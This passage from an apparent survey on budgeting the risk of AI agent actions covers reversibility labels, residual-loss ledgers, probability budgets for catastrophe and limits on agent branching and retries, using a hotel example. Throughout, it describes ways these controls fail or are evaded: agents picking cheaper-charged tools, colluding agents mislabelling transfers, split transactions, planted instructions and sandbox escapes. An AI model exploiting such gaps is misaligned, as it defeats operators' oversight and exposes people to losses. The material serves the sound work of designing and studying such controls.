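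If reversing an edit counts as another edit, a mistake and its repair each use 0.05 of the agent's budget, which discourages repairs. Returning the first 0.05 after a repair would remove that problem, but an agent could then regain budget by restoring an old copy over a colleague's work. The return should at least depend on a check that later changes survived.

An operator could give the folder a charge of 50 to reflect its importance. The score would then measure how much is lost, which is closer to basing the charge on the loss that remains after recovery.

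### Harm before the undo

A perfect undo doesn't cancel what happened in the meantime. If the agent enters a room rate of 12 dollars instead of 120, staff can restore the row in seconds, but guests who booked in the last hour will expect the lower price. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this a phantom compensation, as when a company withdraws an offer that a supplier has already acted on. The agent can't undo the supplier's action. Similarly, recovering PocketOS's data didn't undo the outage for its customers.

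Waghmare and Sufi partly address this by putting changes to access or availability in R3, even if they are technically easy to reverse. They also say that reversibility shouldn't replace a judgment of severity. A low score on a sensitive database row therefore doesn't justify letting the agent edit it freely.

Many actions can be undone only for a limited time, such as the 48 hours that PocketOS's cloud provider now allows. Suppose the hotel had the same arrangement, charged 0.05 for a deletion and renewed the agent's budget every night. By the time the deletion became permanent, its small charge would no longer be on the ledger. The shopping agent's charge similarly rises from 3 to 12 when the order ships. The ledger could keep such actions open and add the rest of the charge at the deadline, or it could charge the full amount at the start and return most of it if someone confirms before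 the deadline that the action was right.

### Who writes the labels

The same action gets different labels in different schemes. Zhai and colleagues use a sent email as an example of a compensable action, because the agent can send a correction. Reversibility Classes labels a sent email R4, and POLAR gives it 0 for recoverability. If the hotel treated emails as partly compensable and counted each one as 0.3, the day's total would fall from 67 to 25, even though the agent did the same things. A cap is therefore meaningful only with the labels the operator had in mind when choosing it.

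Even within one scheme, the right label often depends on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered text from a richer editor. They also tested Git, a system that tracks versions of code, where the tool for saving a set of changes had the label R1 in the registry. Its documented undo worked in ordinary cases, but when the changes were part of an unfinished merge, it restored the files and lost Git's record of the merge.

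Whoever supplies a label can also make the charge too low, by mistake or on purpose. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* surveyed Model Context Protocol tools and found that only 12.9% had a provider's label that settled whether they were destructive. Many more had such a label, but it didn't apply because the tool was also labeled read-only. Only 3.1% of the tools were labeled destructive. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers not to trust tool descriptions by default, because they may not match the code.

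These marks matter a lot if software turns them directly into permissions. When Waghmare and Sufi did this for 481 tools, 118 landed in a different class than in the registry. For 20 tools, the marks would have let the agent act without asking where the registry required approval.

An agent can use less of its budget without changing the labels by choosing another tool that has the same effect. If deleting a file counts as 1 against the budget and editing it counts as 0.05, the agent can erase the file's contents with an edit that counts as only 0.05. Labels that depend on a call's arguments help, but they need to be set carefully. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

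Reversibility Classes treats unknown tools as irreversible, which protects the operator against missing labels but not wrong ones. POLAR has a similar weakness. If its author lists a way to undo a tool's effect but forgets that the tool also emails a customer, POLAR may approve the call. The most reliable check is to try the undo on a copy of the system that includes changes someone else made after the call.

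## The loss that remains after recovery

The deleted folder and one email get the same reversibility score, because nobody can take back either. Residual loss is what remains after people have undone, compensated for and recovered whatever they can. It differs between the two because it depends on how much was at stake as well as on how much people can get back.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the idea from bank lending, where the loss on a failed loan is the share that the bank can't recover. If an action would cause a loss m with no recovery, its residual loss is

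$$m\,(1-\psi),\qquad \psi=\Pr(\text{noticed in time})\times\Pr(\text{repaired}\mid\text{noticed in time}).$$

Suppose a wrong edit to a booking would cost the hotel's staff 0.2 hours if nobody fixed it. If staff notice 97% of wrong edits in time and can repair 98% of those, ψ is 0.95 and the residual loss is about 0.01 hours. If they notice only half in time, the residual loss rises to about 0.1 hours, even though the backup is just as good.

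With similar estimates for the other writes, the example day looks like this.

| Action | Number | Staff hours lost for good, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a backed-up row | 120 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Email | 60 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Deletion of the folder | 1 | 200 | 200.0 |
| All writes | 181 | | 207.2 |

The lookups add nothing to the total under this measure, and the 30 answers count against a disclosure budget instead. Deleting the folder makes up 97% of the total, compared with about 1.5% under the reversibility score. Any daily cap from 7.2 hours to just under 200 allows all the edits and emails but stops the deletion, so the hotel's manager doesn't have to choose the cap very precisely.

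Each of these charges is the loss if the action is a mistake. Most edits are correct and lose nothing. An operator can multiply each charge by the probability of a mistake to get the expected loss, but this also requires a good estimate of that probability.

The charge also depends on whose losses count. If an agent sends a cancellation notice by mistake, the staff may lose six minutes and the guest a night's sleep, but a budget in staff hours counts only the six minutes.

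An action's charge also depends on what the action is compared with. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) charges each action for the risk it adds over a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. An action that reduces risk incurs no charge, but it earns no credit that the agent could use for other actions. The default is fixed in advance because an operator who had already seen the charge could lower it by choosing a riskier default.

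### Averages, percentiles and tails

Nobody knows in advance how much of a loss people will recover, so a ledger needs one number to represent the range of outcomes. Mohammadi's Irreversibility Budget, developed at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, uses the 95th percentile of the residual loss. In its simulated purchases, the company recovers 75% of the price on average, but less than 48% in the worst 5% of cases. A 15,000-dollar purchase therefore has an average residual loss of 3,750 dollars but counts as 7,800 dollars against the budget.

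This is value at risk applied to what remains after recovery. Percentiles can't be soundly added together, and a percentile ignores everything beyond it. Suppose there is a 96% chance that someone has another copy of the hotel's folder. The 95th percentile of the loss is then zero, so the ledger would deduct nothing from the agent's budget for deleting the folder. The expected loss is 8 hours. Expected shortfall, the average over the worst 5% of cases, is 160 hours, because the folder is gone in four of those five percentage points.

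Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service agents that can make irrevocable transfers shows how much the choice of loss measure can matter. With no controls, the 99th percentile of financial loss per session was about 17,000 dollars, while the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about 166,000 dollars. As they added review and rollback, the percentile fell below the limit of 2,500 dollars, but the average never did. Those controls made bad transfers rarer but did not recover any of the money.

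Mohammadi chose value at risk because operators know it and simulating it takes little computation, but the rest of the design would also work with expected shortfall. Expected shortfall seems clearly better for the hotel. Adding up its charges also never understates the combined risk, since the expected shortfall of a combined loss never exceeds the sum of the separate expected shortfalls.

### Reserve, confirm and cancel

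The Irreversibility Budget keeps three ledgers for each action, covering the agent, the workflow it belongs to, and the tenant (the organisation that owns the agents). The accounting has three steps.

1. *Reserve.* Before the action, the software reserves its charge in all three ledgers, or blocks the action if any of them lacks room.
2. *Confirm.* Once the action has taken effect, its reserved amount becomes a permanent entry for that window.
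3. *Cancel.* If the action doesn't go ahead, or if compensation succeeds, the software returns the amount.

Suppose the hotel's agent has used 7.2 of its 20 hours and tries to delete an old folder that would take 10 hours to rebuild. The deletion fits within the agent's own limit. But if all the front-desk agents together have used 55 of their 60 hours, the deletion would bring the workflow's total to 65, so the software blocks it. The software updates all three ledgers in a single operation because otherwise two agents could both claim the same remaining hours.

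A person can approve an action that doesn't fit within the remaining budget. The action then counts against a separate allocation for exceptions, so repeated approvals don't enlarge the ordinary budget without anyone noticing.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes an earlier system that charges individual actions against a reserve. The system sorts actions into seven classes and replaces those that don't fit within the reserve with safer versions, such as a logged proposal instead of a deletion. It tracks one agent's run at a time, whereas Mohammadi's ledgers cover many agents. Chen found that the reserve needed to release half of the proposed authority varied from 289 to 6,457 units across four test environments, so a cap that suits one job may be useless for another.

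The cancel step is the easiest to get wrong. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe two agents that may make one payment each. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns A's unit to the shared pool. B spends that unit too, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments on a budget of two, although every step looked correct. Zhu and Wang count an uncertain action against the budget until the receiving service proves that the action did not happen and cannot happen later.

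They also don't treat compensation as proof that the agent stayed within its budget. A refund after a duplicate purchase may fail or cost money, so they record it as a further action with its own charge. Mohammadi returns the amount to the budget after successful compensation. That fits the definition of residual loss if the refund was complete, but anything the compensation didn't restore should stay on the ledger.

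Some operators may not want recovery to count at all. In *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), a harmful event such as a leak or an unauthorised payment stays on the ledger even if someone later repairs the damage. This suits a company that has to report every incident, but it would count an error that staff fixed within a minute the same as one that nobody fixed.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

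Mohammadi tested the Irreversibility Budget in a simulation that counts only dollars. The simulation doesn't show how to value a lost folder or a leaked record, and its dollar results don't transfer to staff hours. The accounting does carry over to other units: reserving part of the budget before acting, keeping one total for many agents, and the ways wrong charges can stop that total from limiting losses.

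In the simulation, 50 agents may each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars under an individual rate limit, and their company tolerates 250,000 dollars of residual loss per day. A day has 1,000 time steps, and during 50 of them a price alert makes every agent a hundred times as likely to propose a purchase. Each agent proposes about three purchases a day, 2.5 of them during the alert.

Mohammadi ran each setup 300 times. With only the individual limits, the 50 agents exceeded the company's limit in every run, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the ledger, they never exceeded it, and average exposure was 0.48 times the limit, because a full ledger counts 52 cents against the limit for each dollar of purchases, while the average loss is 25 cents per dollar.

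| Agents | Average exposure with individual limits only, as a multiple of the company's limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

The ledger kept exposure near 0.48 times the limit at every size. The factor of 48 is less surprising given that the company's limit stayed at 250,000 dollars while the number of agents grew, so exposure without the ledger rose in proportion. But companies do add agents without raising the company's limit, and an agent's individual limit doesn't account for how many other agents there are.

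Waiting for losses to appear worked poorly. Mohammadi tried a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. With a delay of 50 time steps, they ended at 2.2 times the limit, barely better than with no shared control, because the burst was over by the time the information arrived.

The ledger also limited the total when an attacker split a transfer of 1.5 million dollars into pieces below the individual cap. The individual limits let the full amount through, while the ledger let through 459,000 dollars however finely the attacker divided it. That amount, charged at 52 cents per dollar, nearly fills the budget. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount let through to 200,000 dollars.

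Chen proves a more general version of this result. Let E be the total exposure so far and Φ a function that turns exposure into a total charge. An action that adds ΔE costs

$$\Phi(E+\Delta E)-\Phi(E).$$

These charges add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, because the intermediate values cancel. With Φ(E) = E²/10, destroying 10 hours of work at once incurs a charge of 10. Destroying 1 hour ten times incurs charges of 0.1, 0.3, and so on up to 1.9, which also total 10. An operator can therefore charge more for each further loss without giving agents a lower total for splitting a loss into smaller ones.

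The theorem covers only one ledger, and an attacker can still gain by splitting a loss between ledgers or windows. In Mohammadi's test, an attacker who spread a campaign over three windows got 72% of it through, because the budget renewed with each window. A single longer ledger with 1.5 times the limit didn't solve this, since it either halted ordinary work or had no effect.

The budget also delayed legitimate work. All routine purchases before the alert went through, but only 14% of those during the burst did, and those after the burst had to wait for the next window. Allowing a person to approve up to 50 exceptions per window restored activity after the burst to 93% and added 75,000 dollars of exposure. The count of runs over the limit excludes these approved amounts. When one workflow misbehaved, capping it at 60% of the shared budget let a neighbouring workflow complete 89% of its work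 instead of 48%.

The best evidence for using residual loss as a unit is a comparison with purchase prices. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much value as an equally safe cap on prices. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the two kinds of purchase became more alike, so a company whose actions are about equally recoverable gains little from estimating residual loss.

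### When the charges are wrong

All of those successes assumed correct charges. Mohammadi then made the charges wrong in several ways.

| What went wrong | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Every charge was half of what it should have been | 32% |
| Colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with charges corrected after 5 time steps | 39% |

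Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget. Average exposure under a full ledger then rises from 0.48 to about 0.96 times the limit, so ordinary variation pushes many runs over. Doubling the budget directly gave almost the same result, with up to 33% of runs over the limit. In both cases the ledger showed nothing unusual. Charging four times too much let through only 5% of the proposed value, but someone would soon notice and fix the error. Uncertain charges should therefore be set too high rather than too low.

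A million dollars got through in mislabelled transfers. In the full design, a trusted registry labels each action by type, based on the tool and the request, so the agent can't supply the label. The result shows how much the design depends on that registry.

The alert case is harder to prevent because nobody lies. The software charges 52 cents per dollar, which is right for a normal day, but the average loss has risen to 75 cents. Updating the charges helps only if someone recognises the change almost immediately, and a delay of ten time steps was no better than never updating. The agents propose about 2.5 purchases per step during the burst, and the whole budget covers about 32 median purchases, so even an empty ledger would fill in about 13 steps.

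Always charging for an action's full loss, without deducting what could be recovered, would prevent this failure, but it would also rule out the extra work that residual-loss charges allow. A compromise is to raise the charge for each additional action of the same type when many agents propose such actions at once. Mohammadi suggests charges of this kind but hasn't shown how to set them reliably.

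### Losses that arrive together

Charges can be added up even if the losses aren't independent. If all recoveries rose and fell together but each kept its normal range, the sum of the 95th-percentile charges would still cover the total loss 95% of the time. The alert caused trouble because it made the individual losses worse as well as making them happen at the same time.

Nagaraj and Lee expect an attack to worsen several factors in the loss at once. In their simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, lowers the recoverable share from 85% to 25% and multiplies the reach of each action by 2.5. Multiplying the averages of these three factors gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average is $1,775 because the bad values occur together. Attacks affected 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%. The parameters are illustrative, so the direction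 of the error, an underestimate, is more informative than its size.

Shared causes also remove the benefit of spreading risk over many agents. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average. If each of N agents has variance σ² and any two have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

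Adding agents shrinks only the first term. Suppose the losses from each of 50 hotel agents have a standard deviation of 10 hours. The standard deviation of the total is about 71 hours if the losses are independent, and about 357 hours if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

To measure such correlations, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders that reacted to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated enough across models that even an unlimited number of models together would have kept about half the variance of a single model. The correlation grew with the models' general capability. Whether two models had the same developer made no significant difference, which suggests that buying agents from several companies may spread the risk less than hoped, though the comparison had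 only 21 pairs of models.

Trading orders are a special case, so Mohammadi looked for common behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public agent benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. On 165 customer-service tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, the task largely determined which external action they took. In AgentDojo, where researchers plant malicious instructions in the agents' data, each planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of runs on average, across different tasks.

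The AgentDojo result is more informative, because agents given the same customer-service task should act alike anyway. But both results concern actions, and neither shows how much anyone would have lost or how often a common trigger reaches all of a company's agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that agents built on the same model may fail together, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one cause will produce many claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates this risk as low or manageable for AI today but expects that to change quickly.

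### A ledger that increased harm

A simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Mohammadi's result. CASEL is software that decides how carefully to check each action before an agent takes it. It estimates the probability p that the action is wrong and the harm c, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a wrong action would cause. It can then let the action proceed, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person. It chooses the option with the lowest sum of remaining expected harm and a penalty for checking.

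The researchers also tested a version with a ledger. Each unchecked action added its expected harm, pc, to the total for that run. The software had to check any action that would have taken the total over 0.08. Both versions used the same amount of computation for checks.

| Version | Runs with a seriously harmful action | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks based on uncertainty alone | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
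| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL with the ledger | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

The ledger made CASEL worse because it often filled up late in a run, after which even low-risk actions needed checks. To fit these checks within the same amount of computation, the version with the ledger had to run fewer checks at the start, so more of the dangerous actions went ahead.

The hotel could have the same problem. Suppose its daily cap is 205 staff hours and the agent deletes the folder first thing in the morning. The deletion fits within the cap. After the 120 edits, 3.8 hours remain, enough for 38 emails. The last 22 emails then need a check although each puts only six minutes at risk, and checking the deletion would have been far more useful.

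Mohammadi compared a ledger with having no limit on the total, and measured whether the total exceeded the limit. Once the ledger was full, it blocked further purchases, and the simulation did not count the attention that a block might require. Zhang and colleagues compared a ledger with a better way to use a fixed amount of checking, and measured harm. Their ledger triggered checks once it was full, and they assumed that these checks would miss 42% of errors. So a ledger can stop a total from growing even when it is a poor way to decide which actions deserve attention.

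The two studies also concern different dangers. In Mohammadi's study, each purchase is acceptable and only the total is excessive. The main measure in the CASEL study counts runs with at least one seriously harmful action. An action with a 5% chance of causing harm of 0.8 adds only 0.04 to the ledger, so the ledger doesn't trigger a check on it while at least half the budget remains.

Comparing the versions at equal computation also understates the ledger's value if people's time is scarcer than computation. The version with a ledger asked people about half as often, and when the number of requests to people was equal, it did about as well as CASEL without a ledger.

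Zhang and colleagues prove that a ledger limits the total expected harm of unchecked actions if no charge is below the true expected harm. In their simulation, 54% of the unchecked actions broke this condition because the charges were best estimates, which are often too low. Actual harm from unchecked actions exceeded a budget of 0.08 by 2% and a budget of 0.04 by 10%. Chen's guarantee has a similar condition. If every charge is an upper bound with high probability, the total stays within the budget with that same probability.

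These results all come from simulations with assumed error rates for the checks, but they suggest that the hotel should base how closely it checks each action on that action's own risk, and keep the ledger as a separate limit on the total. The folder deletion would then go to a person at any time of day.

### Losses with no common unit

Staff hours can stand for rebuilding a folder or correcting an email, but not very well for a guest's leaked diagnosis. An operator with several kinds of loss can cap each separately or combine them in a weighted sum,

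$$w_1C_1+w_2C_2+\dots+w_kC_k\le B,$$

where each C is the total for one kind of loss and each w is its weight. The weights act as exchange rates. If an hour has a weight of 1 and a unit of privacy loss ε has a weight of 5, the agent may use one more unit of ε whenever it saves five hours.

Suppose the hotel would accept 20 staff hours and an ε of 3.0 per day, and sets B to 35 to allow both. On a day with no edits or emails, the agent could then use an ε of 7. An analyst's odds about a guest could shift by a factor of up to about 1,100, instead of 20. The guests don't benefit from the staff hours saved. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework that adds up risks from an AI system's data, hardware and models, has the same weakness, because unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another.

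Separate caps prevent this. Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a list of amounts, each with its own limit, and forbid exchanges between them unless someone has authorised a conversion. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars or into a breach of the rules, and that setting one hides a value judgment in a constant. They would assign each cap to the department responsible for it, such as finance, security or compliance, and leave trade-offs between caps to a risk committee or the board.

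Separate caps still require a value judgment about how much of each loss to accept. They can also stop useful work, which becomes more likely as caps are added. They would halt the agent on a day that needs 21 staff hours and discloses nothing, but not on a day that uses all of every budget. A weighted sum seems reasonable for losses that the same people bear and would willingly trade, such as staff hours and refund costs, but harm to guests needs its own cap.

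*G-CARB* avoids exchange rates in another way. Its ledger has five categories, including privacy, money and irreversible actions, and records a 1 if a run has an event in any of them. The operator caps the average share of runs with a 1. The operator doesn't have to compare a leak to a payment, but a run that leaks one record counts the same as a run that leaks a thousand and empties an account.

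When nobody can estimate losses, an operator can assign points instead. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, trace this idea to a 2004 report by JASON, which proposed risk tokens for access to classified documents. One token stood for a day's access to one electronic document by an average person with Secret clearance. In their own proposal for agents, read access might count for 1 point, write access for 3 and administrative access for 9, for as long as the agent holds it. They describe the points as a way to discourage excessive access, not as an estimate of loss. Points are easy to set, but a manager can't work out from a total of 60 how much the company could lose.

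Some losses are so large that a cap can be met only by making them less likely. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a limit B on the average loss over the worst share s of cases. If an irreversible event causes a loss of at least θ with probability p, and p is less than s, that average is at least θp/s. If θp/s exceeds B, rollback and recovery elsewhere cannot meet the limit. Suppose the agent has a 0.4% chance each day of deleting the 200-hour folder. The average loss over the worst 1% of days is then at least 80 hours, so to meet a limit of 20 hours the hotel must make the deletion less likely, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete it.

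Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only removing the ability to act is enough, but this depends on their assumption that review can't stop the irreversible action. If a reviewer at the hotel caught 90% of these deletions before they ran, the bound would fall to 8 hours, below the limit of 20.

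## The probability of catastrophe

If a possible loss is so large that no recovery effort could bring it under a cap, an operator can budget the chance of the loss instead. The operator first names a catastrophe, which for the hotel chain might be any event that costs more than a million dollars. The operator then sets δ, the highest acceptable probability that the catastrophe happens at any point in the run. Each authorisation to act uses some of δ, and the agent must stop or ask when too little is left.

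Control engineers have divided up probabilities like this for almost two decades. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces the method, called risk allocation, to work by Ono and Williams in 2008. A planner might accept a 1% chance of a collision over a whole route, then give more of that 1% to a narrow passage than to open ground. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the method.

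### Free exploration, charged authority

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies this idea to agents that create other agents, called branches. A coding agent asked to repair a live service may start several branches to find the fault and draft patches, and those may start more. Most of them can work in a sandbox, such as a copy of the code with no network access. If outside controls make it impossible to cause the catastrophe from the sandbox, the branches there use computing time but none of the probability budget. A branch uses that budget only when it gains the power to cause the catastrophe, for instance by getting permission to deploy code. Wang calls this scheme Progressive Risk Vesting.

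Software that the branches can't alter handles each request for such power.

1. It rejects requests that break fixed rules about permissions and destinations.
2. For the rest, it computes a certificate, which is an upper bound on the probability that granting the request causes the catastrophe.
3. If the certificate exceeds the remaining budget, it denies the request or asks for a narrower one.
4. Otherwise it deducts the certificate from the budget and authorises one execution with fixed arguments.

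The charge stays on the ledger even if nothing goes wrong. If it were removed after a harmless outcome, an agent could take the same risk indefinitely. A retry needs a new certificate, and so does a request that a person has approved. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), this charge is part of a larger scheme that also tracks which version of an agent holds which authority.

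An agent can search more widely if its budget is charged for authority instead of for each new branch. Wang simulated an agent with a budget of 0.05 and a charge of 0.01. If every new branch incurs the charge, the agent can compare at most five candidates. If only the chosen branch does, the agent can compare as many as are worth the computing time, which was 14 in the simulation. This raised the average net value of the result by 5.75%. The candidates were random numbers, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much real agents would benefit.

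Leaving sandboxed actions out of an agent's budget is safe only if the sandbox works. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 reported incidents and found that in 19 of them, an environment meant to be isolated had an open route to the outside. A ledger that exempts sandboxed actions would have deducted nothing from those agents' budgets.

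### Why the charges add up

Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th authorisation causes the catastrophe. Let 𝓕ᵢ₋₁ be everything the software knows before granting it, including whatever led the agent to choose this request. The certificate aᵢ must satisfy

$$\Pr(H_i\mid\mathcal F_{i-1})\le a_i,$$

and the certificates must total at most δ in every run. Wang's theorem states that the probability of any catastrophe is then at most δ. The proof takes one line:

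$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_i H_i\Big)\le\sum_i\Pr(H_i)=\sum_i\mathbb E\big[\Pr(H_i\mid\mathcal F_{i-1})\big]\le\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i a_i\Big]\le\delta.$$

The first step is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, which limits the chance that at least one of several events happens to at most the sum of their chances. The second step holds because conditional probabilities average out to the overall probability. The last two steps use the conditions on the certificates.

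The proof doesn't multiply probabilities, so the events don't have to be independent. Suppose two actions each have a 0.001 chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 0.002 if the two failures never coincide, 0.001999 if they are independent, and 0.001 if they always coincide. The sum is the worst case, so a common cause can make the ledger too strict but never too lenient. The bound also holds when the agent uses earlier results to decide what to request and when to stop.

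The sum of the risks at each step can be far higher than the true risk when many steps share one danger. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) calls this way of splitting risk over time potentially "severely conservative". If a robot spends a second near a wall and its software checks for a collision a hundred times, the software may count almost the same risk a hundred times.

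### Pricing the example day

Suppose the hotel sets δ at 0.002 for the day and uses these certificates.

| Action | Number | Charge each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, answer or backed-up edit | 550 | 0 | 0 |
| Email | 60 | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |
| Deletion of the folder | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Whole day | 611 | | 0.0016 |

The day fits, with 0.0004 left over. That would cover another 40 emails but not another deletion.

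The charges set to zero matter as much as the others, because even a backed-up edit may have a small chance of causing a very large loss before anyone restores the row. If each of the 120 edits were charged 0.00001, they would add 0.0012 and bring the day's total to 0.0028, well over the cap.

If the agent used a daily cap of 0.002 in full every day and the days were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 52%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a daily cap of about 0.000027, which is enough for two emails.

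### Estimates that fail after selection

The certificate has to be right for the request the agent actually makes, given how the agent came to make it. Wang gives an example in which half of all branches have no chance of causing harm and the other half have a chance of 2r. A monitor that reports r for every branch is right on average. But if the parent agent requests authority only for the difficult or suspicious branches, and those are the dangerous half, the true risk of each authorised branch is 2r.

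Suppose the hotel's figure of 0.001 for a deletion is such an average, with half of the folders at 0 and half at 0.002. If the agent requests deletions only for folders at 0.002, perhaps because staff have already cleared out the safe ones, the day's true total is 0.0026, but the ledger still shows 0.0016.

Selection also distorts risk estimates. If an agent drafts twenty versions of a request and submits the one with the lowest estimated risk, it will tend to pick a version whose risk the monitor has underestimated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the bias in a similar case, where a change makes a model worse by an amount e and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The error averages zero over all measurements, but among changes accepted because they measured as improvements, the measurement is too favourable by about 1.53e on average.

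Repeated attempts have a similar effect. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) studies a portfolio agent, with no language model, that regenerates its market scenarios until they pass a check. A union bound can correct for this only if the number of attempts is limited and the check is valid for each attempt individually. If a check wrongly passes a dangerous request 1% of the time, ten attempts could raise the chance of a wrongful pass to 10%. Progressive Risk Vesting doesn't deduct anything from the budget for rejected requests, so the certificate for an accepted request must account for the earlier rejections.

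Multiplying average success rates can understate the probability of catastrophe even without any selection. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden condition that holds in a share r of runs and makes every step towards a dangerous goal succeed. Each step succeeds with probability r on average, so multiplying would give r² for two steps, but the true probability is r. If r is 1%, the true probability is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

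A more cautious approach is to count the worst plausible case against the budget. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tests a guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm under any theory that still fits the data reasonably well. In simulations, it tended to overestimate the harm, which is safe but uses up the budget faster.

### One authorised child per agent

Without a ledger, the total risk from a family of agents depends heavily on how freely they pass on authority. In Wang's model, each authorised agent creates m candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s, so an authorised agent has R = ms authorised children on average. Each authorised agent independently causes a catastrophe with probability p. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the family when the number of children follows a Poisson distribution.

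| Authorised children per agent | p = 0.5% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When agents have fewer than one child each on average (R < 1), the family dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) members, or 2.5 when R is 0.6. The total risk of catastrophe is then roughly p/(1 − R), where p is each agent's risk, so making each agent 500 times safer makes the family almost 500 times safer. When R is exactly 1, the total risk shrinks only with the square root of p, and the same improvement reduces it by a factor of about 22. When R is above 1, the family has some chance of growing forever, and if it does, the endless chances of failure make a catastrophe certain, however small p is. When R is 1.4, the chance of endless growth is 51.10%, and no improvement in the individual agents can bring the total risk below that.

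The number of branches matters much less than the number that receive authority. An agent can create three candidates at a time and stay below the threshold if fewer than a third of them receive authority.

The threshold is mainly useful for planning, because real families can't grow forever and a ledger stops them when the budget runs out. If each authorisation uses an amount *a* of the budget, the expected total is *a*/(1 − R). With *a* = 0.001 and a cap of 0.002, the expected total stays within the cap only if R is at most 0.5. The model also assumes that agents fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that they all share a defect that would certainly cause the catastrophe, the total risk is at least 1%, however few children they have.

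### How many attempts to allow

An agent that keeps trying at a hard task may eventually try something forbidden. Bouke models each attempt as having four possible outcomes: the agent completes the task, stops safely, escapes its approved scope, or continues to the next attempt. The hazard of an outcome is its probability at an attempt, given that the run has lasted that long. Write s for completion, g for a safe stop and e for escape, and let h = s + g + e. If the hazards stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

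$$F(K)=\sum_{t=1}^{K}e\,(1-h)^{t-1}=\frac{e}{h}\Big[1-(1-h)^K\Big].$$

Requiring F(K) ≤ δ and solving for K gives the largest permitted number of attempts:

$$K_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1-\delta h/e)}{\ln(1-h)}\right\rfloor .$$

If e/h is no greater than δ, no limit is necessary, because the agent will probably finish or stop before it escapes.

Suppose that at each attempt the hotel's agent has a 4% chance of finishing, a 0.98% chance of stopping safely and a 0.02% chance of an escape that counts as the catastrophe. Then h, their sum, is 0.05. With δ at 0.002, the formula gives ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or 13.5, so the limit is 13 attempts. Adding 0.0002 per attempt would give a limit of 10. The formula gives a higher limit because many runs end early.

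If the task is impossible, s is zero and h falls to 0.01. The limit drops to 10 attempts, and the chance of an escape within 100 attempts rises from 0.4% to 1.3%. If the agent also never stops by itself, it will eventually escape.

The main weakness is the assumption that hazards are constant. An agent may try riskier routes after several failures, or behave differently when it knows that few attempts remain. A limit estimated from runs of 20 attempts therefore may not hold for runs of 100. Hazards also vary between tasks. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures for one cybersecurity evaluation that agents were about 47 times as likely to use an improvised message board to discuss a never-solved task as a solved one. Many of the longest runs are probably on impossible tasks, for which an average hazard is too low.

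Nobody can yet fill in the formula from published evidence. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations, and none recorded everything needed to estimate the hazards. Of these, 79 didn't record running out of attempts separately from failing.

### A cap on expected violations

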